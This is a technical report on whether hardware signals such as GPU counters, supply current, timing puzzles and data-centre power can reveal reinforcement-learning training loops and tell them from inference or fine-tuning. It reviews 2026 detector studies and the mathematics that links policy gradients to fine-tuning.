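Colocated runs also benefit from lower clocks while the GPUs are working. On 32 H100s, reducing the clocks lowered Qwen's power draw in every phase and barely changed how long each phase took. Sharma and colleagues selected settings that reduced speed only slightly, so savings larger than the table's 5 to 12 percent are possible. In a colocated Qwen run on 32 H100s, lowering both clocks to 1,200 megahertz saved 26.6 percent but reduced throughput by 5.8 percent. They also warn that results on GB200s varied substantially from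 run to run.

The asynchronous tests show that chips may wait even when generation and training overlap. With Qwen on 8 generating and 24 training H100s, lowering the training clock to 810 megahertz and the generation clock to 1,830 megahertz reduced throughput by only 0.8 percent, evidently because the training chips had plenty of spare time. The same clocks reduced throughput by 25.9 percent for Nemotron on 16 generating and 64 training chips, where the training chips evidently had little spare time.

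Sharma and colleagues also built a controller that chooses clock speeds during a run. After accounting for the overhead of searching for good settings, it saved 16.9 percent for Qwen with separate synchronous pools and 7.0 percent in a colocated run. In all four asynchronous runs, it ended up slowing only the training chips.

An operator who adopted such a controller would make some loops easier to recognize, because the standard clock counter would show changes of phase that it doesn't show under default power management. With separate synchronous pools, the controller drops waiting chips to 345 megahertz, so their clock readings would fall and rise with every update. In one colocated run, it settled on 1,830 megahertz for generation and 1,425 for training, so the reading on each chip would change with the phase.

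### When the trainer draws less power than the generator

In the Olmo 3 figures, the trainer drew 130 to 220 watts per H100, far less than the generator's roughly 600. A monitor therefore can't assume that the chips drawing more power are training, even though training uses the arithmetic units more heavily than decode. Morrison and colleagues also report 560 to 660 watts for supervised fine-tuning.

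The figure for the generator is less certain than the others. Morrison and colleagues call it an estimate, and the energy totals for all four generators work out to almost exactly 600 watts per chip. Four independent measurements would probably differ more, so the team may have applied one assumed value to every run. The other figures vary from model to model. The next table gives average power, calculated from the reported energy and chip-hours after removing the allowance for other equipment in the data center, and compares the chip-hours spent on generation and training.

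| Olmo 3 model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement-learning trainer | Generator chip-hours per trainer chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning | 575 W | 218 W | 1.0 |
| 32B, reasoning | 660 W | 212 W | 2.5 |
| 7B, instruction-following | 562 W | 159 W | 7.0 |
| 32B, instruction-following | 648 W | 129 W | 1.0 |

The trainer drew little power because it spent about 75 percent of the time waiting, even though the runs were fully asynchronous and used in-flight updates. Morrison and colleagues say that more chips for generation would have helped only partly, because very long responses still held up the work.

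The trainer would use more power on average than the generating chips only if those chips drew less than about 220 watts, so even a large error in their 600-watt estimate would not change the main result. But the power range for supervised fine-tuning extends both above and below 600 watts, so average power could not reliably distinguish it from rollout generation.

The trainer may still draw more power than the generator while working. Suppose the trainer for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model worked a quarter of the time and drew 650 watts while doing so. To reach its 212-watt average, it would have to draw about 66 watts while waiting, which is plausible for an idle chip. These assumptions don't fit the instruction-following model of the same size, whose trainer averaged 129 watts. Working a quarter of the time at 650 watts would bring the average to 162 watts even if waiting used no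 power, so that trainer must have waited longer or drawn less power while working.

Readings taken every second could therefore show bursts of intense training that an hourly average hides. But low average power alone is not enough to identify reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization averaged 272 to 361 watts per chip in the Olmo runs, even though it does not wait for a generator.

The ratio of generating to training chips is no better as a test. The chip-hours in the Olmo runs imply one to seven generating chips per training chip if both pools ran for the same time. Sharma and colleagues used up to four training chips per generating chip, and PipelineRL also used more chips for training than generation.

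### Which arrangement is easiest to recognize

A colocated synchronous run should leave the clearest pattern on a single chip. With every update, the same chip decodes, waits, trains and then decodes again, so an observer can connect decoding with training without knowing which chips belong to the same job.

Jacob and colleagues' method starts training on chips that finish generating early, which would weaken the pattern across the cluster. Each chip that changes roles still alternates between generation and training, but the chips no longer switch at the same time. In some updates of the database-query task, training on the freed chips was almost finished when the last responses ended. The optimizer step still waits for every rollout, so the policy age stays at 0 if there is one step per update. In tests with four to eight chips, updates were up to 1.36 times as fast.

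With separate synchronous pools, a single chip provides weaker evidence. A generating chip that regularly goes idle could be running batches of test questions, and a training chip that does the same could be waiting for data or saving the model. An observer with readings from both pools could check whether one always starts when the other stops. That pattern, combined with weight transfers at each change of phase, might be stronger evidence than a colocated run provides, because colocated weight transfers may never leave the server.

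The ranking is different when power is measured at the building's meter. The next table assumes each chip draws 600 watts while generating, 650 while training and 70 while waiting. It also assumes one chip is enough to generate the last response.

| Arrangement | During full generation | During the last response | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated, 32 chips | 19.2 kW | 2.8 kW | 20.8 kW |
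| Separate synchronous, 32 + 32 | 21.4 kW | 5.0 kW | 23.0 kW |
| Separate synchronous, 8 + 32 | 7.0 kW | 3.3 kW | 21.4 kW |
| Balanced asynchronous, 32 + 14 | 28.3 kW | no common tail | 28.3 kW |

In a colocated run, total power rises by only about 8 percent from full generation to training. The large drop while the last responses finish would be much easier to detect. Total power also changes little with two separate pools of equal size, because one starts drawing power as the other stops. When the training pool is four times as large as the generating pool, total power triples from full generation to training. Other jobs in the same building could obscure any of these changes.

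A balanced asynchronous run leaves the faintest pattern on any single chip, because each chip either generates or trains and doesn't have to stop for long between updates. The pattern is especially faint if the run replaces finished responses continuously and uses in-flight updates without rebuilding the caches. A generating chip then decodes at a nearly constant load, much like a busy chip serving customers. A training chip repeats forward passes, backward passes and optimizer steps, much like one doing supervised fine-tuning. In the worked example, the training chip would wait for only about 3 seconds out of every 140.

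The pools would still have to communicate, because the generator needs new weights and the trainer needs rollouts. An observer would have to find that exchange in network traffic, where sparse updates or adapters can make it very small. It may also be hard to keep the pools perfectly balanced. Jacob and colleagues note that the best division of chips between generation and training changes during a run, even when the two overlap. If an operator keeps the pool sizes fixed while responses grow longer or shorter, one pool could begin to wait for the other, and a rhythm could reappear in its chips' activity.

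## Tests of classifiers that tell training from inference

Four studies from 2026 tested automatic detectors of training that used on-chip counters, the current drawn by a single chip, or the simulated power draw of a whole building. Each detector reached an accuracy or detection rate of at least 96 percent in its main test. However, none of the studies lists a reinforcement-learning loop among its workloads, so the results show at most how well the detectors recognize some parts of such a loop.

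### Why a snapshot is not enough

A detector that relies only on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves through memory, could mistake other AI work for training. Training has a high intensity and decode a low one, but when Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of other AI work on an H100, 101 (35 percent) fell within the range of training. Prefill with small language models matched training almost exactly, and image-recognition networks entered the range when they processed large batches. The forward-only passes in reinforcement learning, which score responses or recompute token probabilities, resemble prefill, so a snapshot of intensity would probably not distinguish them from training either.

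Rahman and Tajdari therefore looked for patterns over time. They recorded nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The 867 training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

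Their software cuts each run into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and calculates 166 figures for each window. These include the average and spread of each counter, and how closely utilization, power and memory use resemble their values 1 to 20 seconds earlier. A random forest then classifies the window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on those figures.

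All windows from a given run were used either to fit the classifier or to test it. The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and mislabeled 3.1 percent of the others as training. With five-second windows, accuracy was still 98.15 percent. A simpler method that only adds up weighted figures reached 89.8 percent. Much of the information therefore seems to lie in combinations of readings.

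The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use has two stages. The first detects whether the chip is running AI. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. That should help with reinforcement learning, where training chips that spend much of their time waiting can draw less power on average than chips generating outputs.

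### The optimizer step as a measured mark

Gargiulo and Kulp used much shorter recordings with far more detail. They made 930 recordings on one H200, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model, they made ten recordings each of inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation (several batches per optimizer step). The remaining 250 recordings covered 25 other conditions, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

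Their classifier, also a two-stage random forest, reached 97 percent accuracy on models it had not processed before. Because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training, a program that labeled every recording as training would have scored 55 percent.

The classifier relies mainly on how the current's fluctuations are distributed across frequencies. Nearly all of them are below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differ most below 200 Hz. Frequencies above 20 kHz made up 0.41 percent of the total in the forward pass, 0.39 percent in inference and 1.47 percent in the optimizer step. The similarity between the forward pass and inference fits with the forward pass being essentially the same work as prefill, and it means the classifier has to identify training by the backward pass and the optimizer step.

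The optimizer step is the easier of the two to recognize because it makes the current dip. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current in the recording),

where "current" means the size of its fluctuations, since the probe does not register a steady level. During forward and backward passes the depth stays near 0. In one set of LoRA recordings, the optimizer step took up only about 1 percent of the five seconds, or 50 milliseconds, yet the median depth was about 0.68. A single step can therefore stand out in a recording that consists almost entirely of inference.

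A chip produces a dip when it goes idle as well as during an optimizer step, and chips in a synchronous reinforcement-learning loop often wait. Gargiulo and Kulp tell the two apart by frequency, counting a dip as an optimizer step only if more than half of its fluctuations are slower than 10,000 cycles a second, because an idle chip's current consists mostly of faster noise. With this check and a minimum dip depth of 0.40, the rule added no false alarms in the recordings they used to set it.

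The dip may be harder to find in a large training run. The H200 in these tests held a whole model and performed the entire optimizer step. In the earlier example with 32 chips, each chip updates one thirty-second of the weights, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If the current fell just as far for only 4 milliseconds, the depth in the 20-millisecond average would be 0.68 × 4/20 ≈ 0.14, well below the cut-off. But the chips also exchange gradients before the step and new weights after it, which could lengthen the quiet period, though that might also change its frequencies. Recordings from a single chip can't show which effect is stronger.

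### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that, unlike both classifiers above, needs no labeled examples of training. It uses recordings of the work an operator has declared, in this case decode, prefill and idle time, and raises an alarm when the chip's activity looks different from them.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random values. An unusual recording ends up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the score threshold so that 5 percent of windows in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. The monitor scores a new five-second window every second and starts an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

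The tests used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights. On the test day, the chip ran 188 complete episodes of training during periods declared as inference, each lasting between 5 and 240 seconds. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. But 47 episodes began while an alarm was already active, so they are weaker evidence than the other 141.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It ran declared decode for only 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, but Kimpson estimates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour.

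Kimpson's test came closest of the four studies to a colocated reinforcement-learning run. The same chip switched between decode and training, and some of the training episodes were about as long as the training phase of an update. But Kimpson does not describe a scoring step or training on the generated text, and the model was about 80 times smaller than the 14-billion-weight model in the earlier examples.

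The method needs a complete set of declared recordings. When Kimpson left out prefill, the detector flagged every prefill window. When idle recordings were missing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. An inspector would notice either omission immediately.

A different mistake was harder to notice. The detector's basic recordings contained only decode, while the recordings for setting the threshold also contained idle time. The idle windows scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly. Kimpson recommends testing such a monitor on known training, of which the faulty one flagged only 0.17 percent.

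An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during ordinary non-AI computing. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out training but discarded each weight update, so an alarm does not prove that a model changed.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which an inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, without needing access to the machine. The chip must try random inputs to a scrambling function until one gives a small enough result. On an Nvidia T4, an older and less powerful chip, this took an average of 19 seconds when the chip was otherwise idle. It took 33 seconds while the chip ran inference with a 1.1-billion-weight model, and 52 seconds with a 7-billion-weight model.

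A single answer is weak evidence because the solving time depends heavily on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging 25 answers reduces the uncertainty to a fifth of the mean, but takes about 14 minutes at 33 seconds per answer. Many reinforcement-learning updates are shorter than that, so the average would combine generation with training. A slow answer also shows only that other work is competing for the chip, which could be either training or inference.

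### Following a cadence in building power

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated readings to test whether a building's power meter could detect training. In synchronous training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange data together, so total power rises and falls with each iteration. The rate of this cycle, called the cadence, is about once a second in a typical large run.

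In the simulation, the power draw of each training run cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. It is high for 55 to 80 percent of each iteration and falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. During inference, power varies irregularly. One large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90 percent of the AI load, and small training jobs make up the rest in both cases. The detector therefore has to identify which kind the large job is despite several weaker training rhythms.

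A real cadence drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow every iteration. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method for following a wandering tone that researchers developed for sonar. The software divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it compares the strength of 23 frequencies, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, with the median strength across that range. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score,

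V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L_j(k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ],

where N is the number of frames, k_j the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j, and L_j the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median. The second sum deducts one point for every frequency step the path moves between frames. A path can follow a slowly drifting cadence at little cost, but jumping between random peaks is expensive. A standard procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the best path without trying every possibility.

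With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second. At the largest drift tested, 1.5, it detected 96 percent. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs without drift but 23 percent at a drift of 0.4.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary billing meter would be far too slow. When each reading was a one-second average, detection fell to 32 percent even with 20 readings a second, because the averaging removed most of the once-a-second rhythm.

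These tests did not involve a real building. The training model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and have not compared it with recorded power. They measured a single A100 and found that the cadence changed its power by only about 0.4 percent. They expect much larger swings in a cluster, where many chips wait for one another at the same time.

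All four detection studies also tested their detectors on disguised training. The detectors caught most of it, but in two studies they caught less than half in the hardest cases.

### False alarms and unfamiliar conditions

A low error rate can still produce many false alarms. If the nine-counter classifier judged each chip every 30 seconds, it would make 2,880 decisions per chip per day. At the measured error rate of 3.1 percent, a chip used only for inference would cause about 90 false alarms a day, and 1,000 such chips would cause about 90,000. An inspector would have to combine decisions over time or raise the threshold. Combining decisions would help less if the errors came mostly from a few kinds of inference, because a job of one of those kinds would cause repeated false alarms.

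The rate in real use could be higher or lower. Rahman and Tajdari note that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is probably what a monitor at a large AI company would record most often.

Their classifier adapted well to new hardware. When they fitted it to eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99 percent every time. Fitting it to only one type was less reliable. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data-center chips.

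Results from the current probe are more mixed. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from the same model of chip. One labeled 2.4 percent of prefill windows as training, while the other, which had been fitted to additional examples of training, labeled all of them that way. A third classifier, which Kimpson built from the published design, also labeled every prefill window as training, but no decode windows.

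If these results carry over to larger models, a classifier could wrongly report training on chips that only generate rollouts and never compute a gradient. Those chips run prefill at the start of each batch and whenever a tool returns text. If a generator rebuilds its caches after receiving new weights, it may do similar work for many seconds.

Classifiers that use the building meter can also mislabel other periodic work as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that repeat at regular intervals but do not train a model, and tested them with three classifiers that use the tracker's score or other features of the power signal. Each classifier labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings of each load as training. All three labeled every recording as training when the load was inference with requests arriving in regular waves, about 0.9 waves a second.

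Kimpson and colleagues suggest that two common kinds of inference could have a similar rhythm: busy groups of servers that run only prefill, and batch inference, such as testing a model on many questions at once. They did not simulate either case separately. Chips can also create rhythms themselves. The A100's power-management system produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. An inspector could list the known rhythms for each building, but would need access to its hardware to do so.

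### No rollout loop among the tested workloads

The table lists the kinds of training and inference that each study tested.

| Study | Readings | Training in the tests | Inference in the tests | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, nine chip types | Supervised training on one or several chips, LoRA | Language models, image classification, speech recognition, image generation | None listed |
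| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one H200 | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, gradient accumulation | Prefill-like passes, no decode | None listed |
| Kimpson | Current of one H200 | Full fine-tuning, LoRA | Decode and prefill | None listed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building power | Synchronous training, fine-tuning | Simulated customer serving | None listed |

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decode, so their 97 percent accuracy doesn't measure how well their classifier recognizes rollout generation. Kimpson and colleagues include a load called "asynchronous training," which is training with irregular iteration times and has no separate pool of chips generating responses.

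A brief literature search found no other study that tested such a classifier on a reinforcement-learning loop, though one may exist.

Adding reinforcement learning to the existing tests would also raise the question of how to label each window. Suppose a researcher labels every window of a colocated run as training, and generation takes 70 percent of the time. The generation windows would look almost the same as windows labeled inference in other runs, so a classifier that judged each window by its content would be wrong on 70 percent of the run according to the labels. A classifier fitted to match those labels would probably start flagging ordinary inference as training. Labeling each phase separately would avoid this, but the classifier could then report only that a chip did both kinds of work.

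### What the detectors would probably report

The following predictions of how the four detectors would respond to reinforcement learning are based on their designs, not on test results. They use the earlier example of a colocated update with 140 seconds of generation and 60 seconds of training, and the corresponding runs with separate pools. The third row assumes the operator has declared only inference and idle time.

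| Detector | Colocated | Separate pools, synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine counters, 30-second windows | Inference and training in turn | Inference on generators; training on trainers, with idle gaps | Inference on generators, training on trainers |
| Current probe, one 5-second recording | Training if the recording includes an optimizer step; otherwise uncertain | The same on trainers; inference on generators | The same on trainers; inference on generators |
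| Comparison with declared work | An alarm in each training phase | Repeated alarms on trainers only | Long or repeated alarms on trainers only |
| Building-power tracker | Probably nothing, unless training iterations are fast | Probably nothing, unless training iterations are fast | Probably nothing, unless training iterations are fast |

The counters would probably reveal training within the first colocated update. If a new 30-second window starts every 15 seconds, an update contains about 13 windows. Two or three would lie entirely within the training phase, and another three or four would include part of it. The chip would appear to alternate between fine-tuning and inference.

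The classifier could not use the 200-second cycle itself because its longest windows last 60 seconds and it compares readings at most 20 seconds apart. The counters record one reading a second, or 200 per cycle, which is enough for a different classifier to search for the repetition.

A single recording from the current probe would often miss the optimizer step. If each 200-second update contains one step, a random five-second recording includes it about 2.5 percent of the time. With eight steps spread through the training phase, the chance is about 20 percent. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one step, an inspector would need 119 random recordings if there is one step per update, or 14 if there are eight. One continuous recording slightly longer than an update would be much more efficient.

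With one optimizer step per update, more than a quarter of random recordings would contain forward and backward passes but no complete optimizer step. The existing results don't show how the classifier would label these recordings, because Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained a complete step. Kimpson likewise excluded windows with only part of a step from the detection rates.

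When generation and training run on separate pools of chips, the result also depends on which chips the inspector measures. The balanced asynchronous run in the earlier example has 32 generating chips and 14 training chips. A probe on one randomly chosen chip would have a 30 percent chance of measuring a training chip, however long it recorded. Probes on five randomly chosen chips would have an 85 percent chance of including at least one training chip.

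The comparison with declared work would work against an operator who had declared only inference. In a colocated run, it should raise an alarm a few seconds after each training phase begins. But if the operator has also declared fine-tuning, the reference recordings would include both decode and training. Each five-second window of the loop could then resemble declared work, and the detector would probably raise no alarm. It scores each window separately, so the order of the work doesn't affect the scores. An agreement that permits inference and fine-tuning but restricts reinforcement learning would therefore need another method.

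The building tracker's search range doesn't go low enough to include 200-second updates, which repeat at 0.005 cycles a second, one-sixtieth of the range's lowest frequency. A five-minute recording also contains only one and a half updates, too few to establish a repeating pattern.

The faster cadence of training would appear only during the training phase, if at all. The trainer would need to complete 18 to 102 iterations in 60 seconds for that cadence to fall within the tracker's search range. Sharma and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues describe runs that imply about one to eight optimizer steps per update. Eight steps in 60 seconds is 0.13 cycles a second, less than half the lowest frequency the tracker searches. Each step may contain a faster rhythm if the chips exchange data after every small batch, as they do with some training software. The tracker could detect that rhythm, although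 it was not designed to.

Long breaks for generation would not necessarily prevent such a detection. In an example without training, the tracker's best path scored 0.73, and the threshold for an alarm was about 0.91. Suppose a training rhythm is present in 30 percent of the frames and the rest score 0.73. The frames with training would then need to average

(0.91 − 0.7 × 0.73) / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

to reach the threshold. Since the score is a logarithm, this corresponds to a rhythm about 3.8 times as strong as the median frequency. Customer serving or other work in the same building could make that harder to achieve.

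In an asynchronous run, the training phases are longer and may leave almost no gaps, but the iterations are no faster. The balanced example takes 137 seconds to train on each batch, so eight optimizer steps would come 17 seconds apart. The training chips would also draw only about a third of the total chip power, whereas one large job drew 90 percent in the simulation. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues found that all three of their classifiers identified every training run that made up half of the load. They did not test a run that shared the meter with its own rollout generators.

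The tracker could search for the slow update cycle instead if it used much longer recordings. At the lowest frequency it now covers, a 16-second frame contains about five cycles. To contain five 200-second updates, a frame would have to last nearly 17 minutes, and 36 overlapping frames would require about five hours of readings. The method allows for some drift, which would help when responses grow longer during training. But cooling, customer demand and other jobs also change over minutes and hours, and the simulation did not test how often they would produce a similar pattern.

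## Can reinforcement learning be told from generation followed by fine-tuning?

An inspector would have to settle two things: whether a model's own responses keep going back into its training, and whether the resulting loop is reinforcement learning. A formula in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, helps to separate them. It covers supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, direct preference optimization, PPO and GRPO. In simplified form it reads

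gradient = average over the training responses of [ c · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. The sign of the coefficient c determines whether training raises or lowers this probability, and its size determines how strongly. The methods differ in where the responses come from and how they set c.

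Hardware signals can provide evidence about where the responses come from. When a policy trains on its own newest output, the training chips have to pause to generate it, or other chips have to generate it for them. The coefficient is a number that the chip multiplies into a gradient it computes anyway, and none of the instruments discussed so far could detect it.

### Signals of a repeated loop

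In the earlier comparison, one operator ran 200 reinforcement-learning updates, while another generated the same number of responses in one round and then fine-tuned on the good ones. Four signals might distinguish the two operators.

| Signal | 200 updates | One round, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from generation to training | 200 | 1 |
| New weights sent to the generator | About 200 times | Never |
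| Training time depends on the generation just before it | Testable 200 times | Testable once |
| Tokens trained on per token generated | Often near 1 | Often below 1, but repeated passes can raise it |

Published training recipes do differ this much in the number of switches. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on grade-school mathematics. The PPO runs generated 1,024 rollouts at a time and made four passes over them in batches of 256, which is 16 optimizer steps per update. A run of 4,000 steps therefore had 250 updates.

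They also tried expert iteration, which repeats a round of generating, filtering and fine-tuning. It generated 96 responses per question in each round and, when the starting model had already been fine-tuned somewhat, reached its best accuracy after two rounds. With about 7,500 training questions, two rounds produce 1.4 million responses, compared with 256,000 for PPO. An observer who judged by the amount of generated text would therefore have mistaken expert iteration for the reinforcement-learning loop.

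Counting switches between generation and training can mislead when two unrelated jobs share a chip. For example, a cloud provider might alternate one customer's batch inference with another customer's fine-tuning. Weight transfers could distinguish this from reinforcement learning, but they may be sparse or never leave the server.

A better sign would be that one phase depends on the other. In a synchronous loop, training can't start until the last response has finished, and more text takes longer to train on. If g_k is the generation time in update k and t_k is the training time that follows, an inspector could calculate the correlation between the changes g_k − g_(k−1) and t_k − t_(k−1). Using changes keeps a slow drift in both times from producing a false correlation. Six hours of 200-second updates give 108 pairs of times, and for unrelated jobs the correlation should stay within about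 0.25 of zero 95 percent of the time. The correlation in a real loop might not be much higher than 0.25, because the longest response determines generation time while the total amount of text determines training time.

When generation and training run on separate groups of chips, the inspector can check whether each group waits for the other. Both do in a synchronous reinforcement-learning loop, but a fine-tuning job keeps training while other chips test its saved models.

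In asynchronous runs, a store of finished rollouts hides this dependence. To reveal it, an inspector with enough authority could ask the operator to pause the generating chips. In the balanced example with a policy-age limit of 3, the trainer should run out of usable rollouts after about three batches, or seven minutes. A dishonest operator could keep the trainer running on old rollouts.

### A test that examines the sequence of work

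These signals suggest testing in two stages, first by labeling short windows and then by looking for a pattern in the labels over several hours. None of the studies discussed here has tried this on reinforcement learning.

1. Label every five-second window on each chip as generation, training, idle or other work, using a classifier fitted to recordings of real loops with each phase labeled separately.
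2. Record a change of phase only when three of five consecutive windows agree.
3. Group the chips that change phase together or exchange data, and add any weight-sized transfers between them.
4. Count the switches over at least six hours, measure how generation and training times vary together, and compare the results with recordings of known loops, fine-tuning jobs and mixed workloads.

The second step uses the alarm rule from Kimpson's monitor. A chip that only generates text fills 4,320 windows in six hours. If the classifier mistakes 3 percent of them for training, it makes about 130 errors, enough to look like a reinforcement-learning loop that switches often between generation and training. If the errors are independent, three or more would fall within five consecutive windows only about once in the six hours. False switches would be more common if the classifier repeatedly mistook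 one kind of inference for training.

The rule can still detect real training phases. A 60-second phase contains at least 11 complete windows, but the rule could miss a phase shorter than about 15 seconds. Kimpson varied the rule from two of three windows to five of five and detected all 188 hidden training episodes each time. The test used a small model on one chip, so the result is only modestly reassuring.

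For the colocated example, the test should count about 108 switches in six hours, compared with at most one for a single round. It would do much worse on a balanced asynchronous run, where each chip could keep the same label all day. Detection would then depend almost entirely on the third step, which needs network records that capture the exchange between the pools. An inspector should run the test on a known loop of each kind before treating a negative result as evidence.

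### Why the same computation serves both

Deciding whether a loop is reinforcement learning is harder than detecting the loop with the test, because in a common case the policy gradient (the gradient that raises expected reward) points in the same direction as the fine-tuning gradient.

Let the reward be 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The chance that the policy answers prompt x correctly is then

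p = Σ π(y | x), summed over the correct responses.

Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, the direction that raises p is

∇p = Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x), summed over the correct responses.

This is an average over responses that the policy itself generates, with incorrect ones counting as zero. If the policy generates M responses and k are correct, the estimate is

policy gradient = (1/M) Σ ∇ log π(y_i | x), summed over the k correct responses.

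Supervised fine-tuning on the same k responses raises their average log-probability, so

fine-tuning gradient = (1/k) Σ ∇ log π(y_i | x), summed over the same k responses,

and therefore

policy gradient = (k/M) × fine-tuning gradient.

In the example with two correct responses out of eight, the factor is 1/4. This makes little difference in practice, because Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. In both cases the chip runs the same forward and backward passes over the same two responses, exchanges the same number of bytes and takes nearly the same optimizer step.

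*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, and noted the method's link to reinforcement learning. Discarding the wrong solutions has the same effect as multiplying their gradients by a reward of zero.

With many prompts, k/M varies from prompt to prompt, so methods can differ in how much weight they give each prompt. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derive what each method maximizes. The plain policy gradient maximizes the average of p. Fine-tuning that averages the correct responses to each prompt maximizes roughly log p, and GRPO maximizes roughly 2·arcsin(√p). Their gradients multiply ∇p by 1, 1/p and 1/√(p(1 − p)), respectively.

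For a prompt that the policy solves 25 percent of the time, the multipliers are 1, 4 and 2.3. At 90 percent they are 1, 1.1 and 3.3, so GRPO puts more weight on nearly solved prompts than the other two do. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p. The choice doesn't matter for hardware monitoring, because it only changes a multiplier.

Fine-tuning on correct responses matches reinforcement learning exactly only while the responses come from the current weights. Let u be a response's probability now divided by its probability when the policy generated it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u in a proof. Reinforcement learning on stored correct responses would raise u, while fine-tuning raises log u, and so raises a lower bound on u. The bound equals u at u = 1, but it is 1.095 at u = 1.1 and 1.69 at u = 2. Generating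 new responses with the new weights brings u back to 1, and that regeneration is the part of the procedure that hardware signals might show.

It is unclear how much the regeneration matters for the finished model. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-weight model on correct responses from the starting model with fine-tuning it on correct responses from the current one. The two did about equally well early on, but fine-tuning on fresh responses was clearly better later. Havrilla and colleagues, however, got better results from two rounds of expert iteration than from 250 PPO updates. Their 7-billion-weight model answered 48 percent of test questions correctly after expert iteration and 43 to 46 percent after PPO. The PPO runs used LoRA, which might have put PPO at a disadvantage. Both studies used small models on mathematics.

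### Giving rejected responses a negative weight

GRPO also trains on the wrong responses, with negative coefficients. In the example, this means four times as much of the same work, and the minus sign adds no computation.

The average direction doesn't change either. The probabilities of correct and incorrect responses add up to 1, so pushing down the incorrect ones has the same gradient as pushing up the correct ones:

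−∇(1 − p) = ∇p.

With enough fresh responses, a single training step would update the model in the same direction whether the trainer used the correct responses, the incorrect ones or both. Real training uses only a few responses per prompt and takes many steps, and under those conditions the three choices give different results. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on incorrect responses works, and preserves more variety in the model's answers than training only on correct ones.

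The choice between the two kinds of loop can have little effect on accuracy. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran both with the veRL software, using 1,024 prompts per update and four responses to each prompt. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, a loop that trained only on correct responses and used PPO's clipping averaged 56.1 percent on three mathematics tests, and GRPO averaged 56.3 percent. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the averages were 27.6 and 28.4 percent.

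Training only on correct responses improved models faster for the first 100 to 200 updates, but GRPO later overtook it, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a rapid loss of variety in the responses. They also found that GRPO's advantage over a simpler policy-gradient method came mostly from ignoring prompts with no correct response. If these results carry over to larger models, an operator would lose little by following a rule against negative weights. An inspector could not enforce that rule using hardware readings.

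Negative weights should change only one signal, the ratio of trained to generated tokens. The next table assumes that the policy solves every prompt a quarter of the time and that all responses are equally long. Its last row comes from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which describes generating 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and training on the best of each 32.

| What the trainer uses | Tokens trained on per token generated |
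|---|---|
| PPO, four passes over all responses | 4 |
| GRPO, all eight responses | 1 |
| GRPO, dropping groups with equal rewards | 0.90 |
| Incorrect responses only | 0.75 |
| Correct responses only | 0.25 |
| Correct responses only, four passes | 1 |
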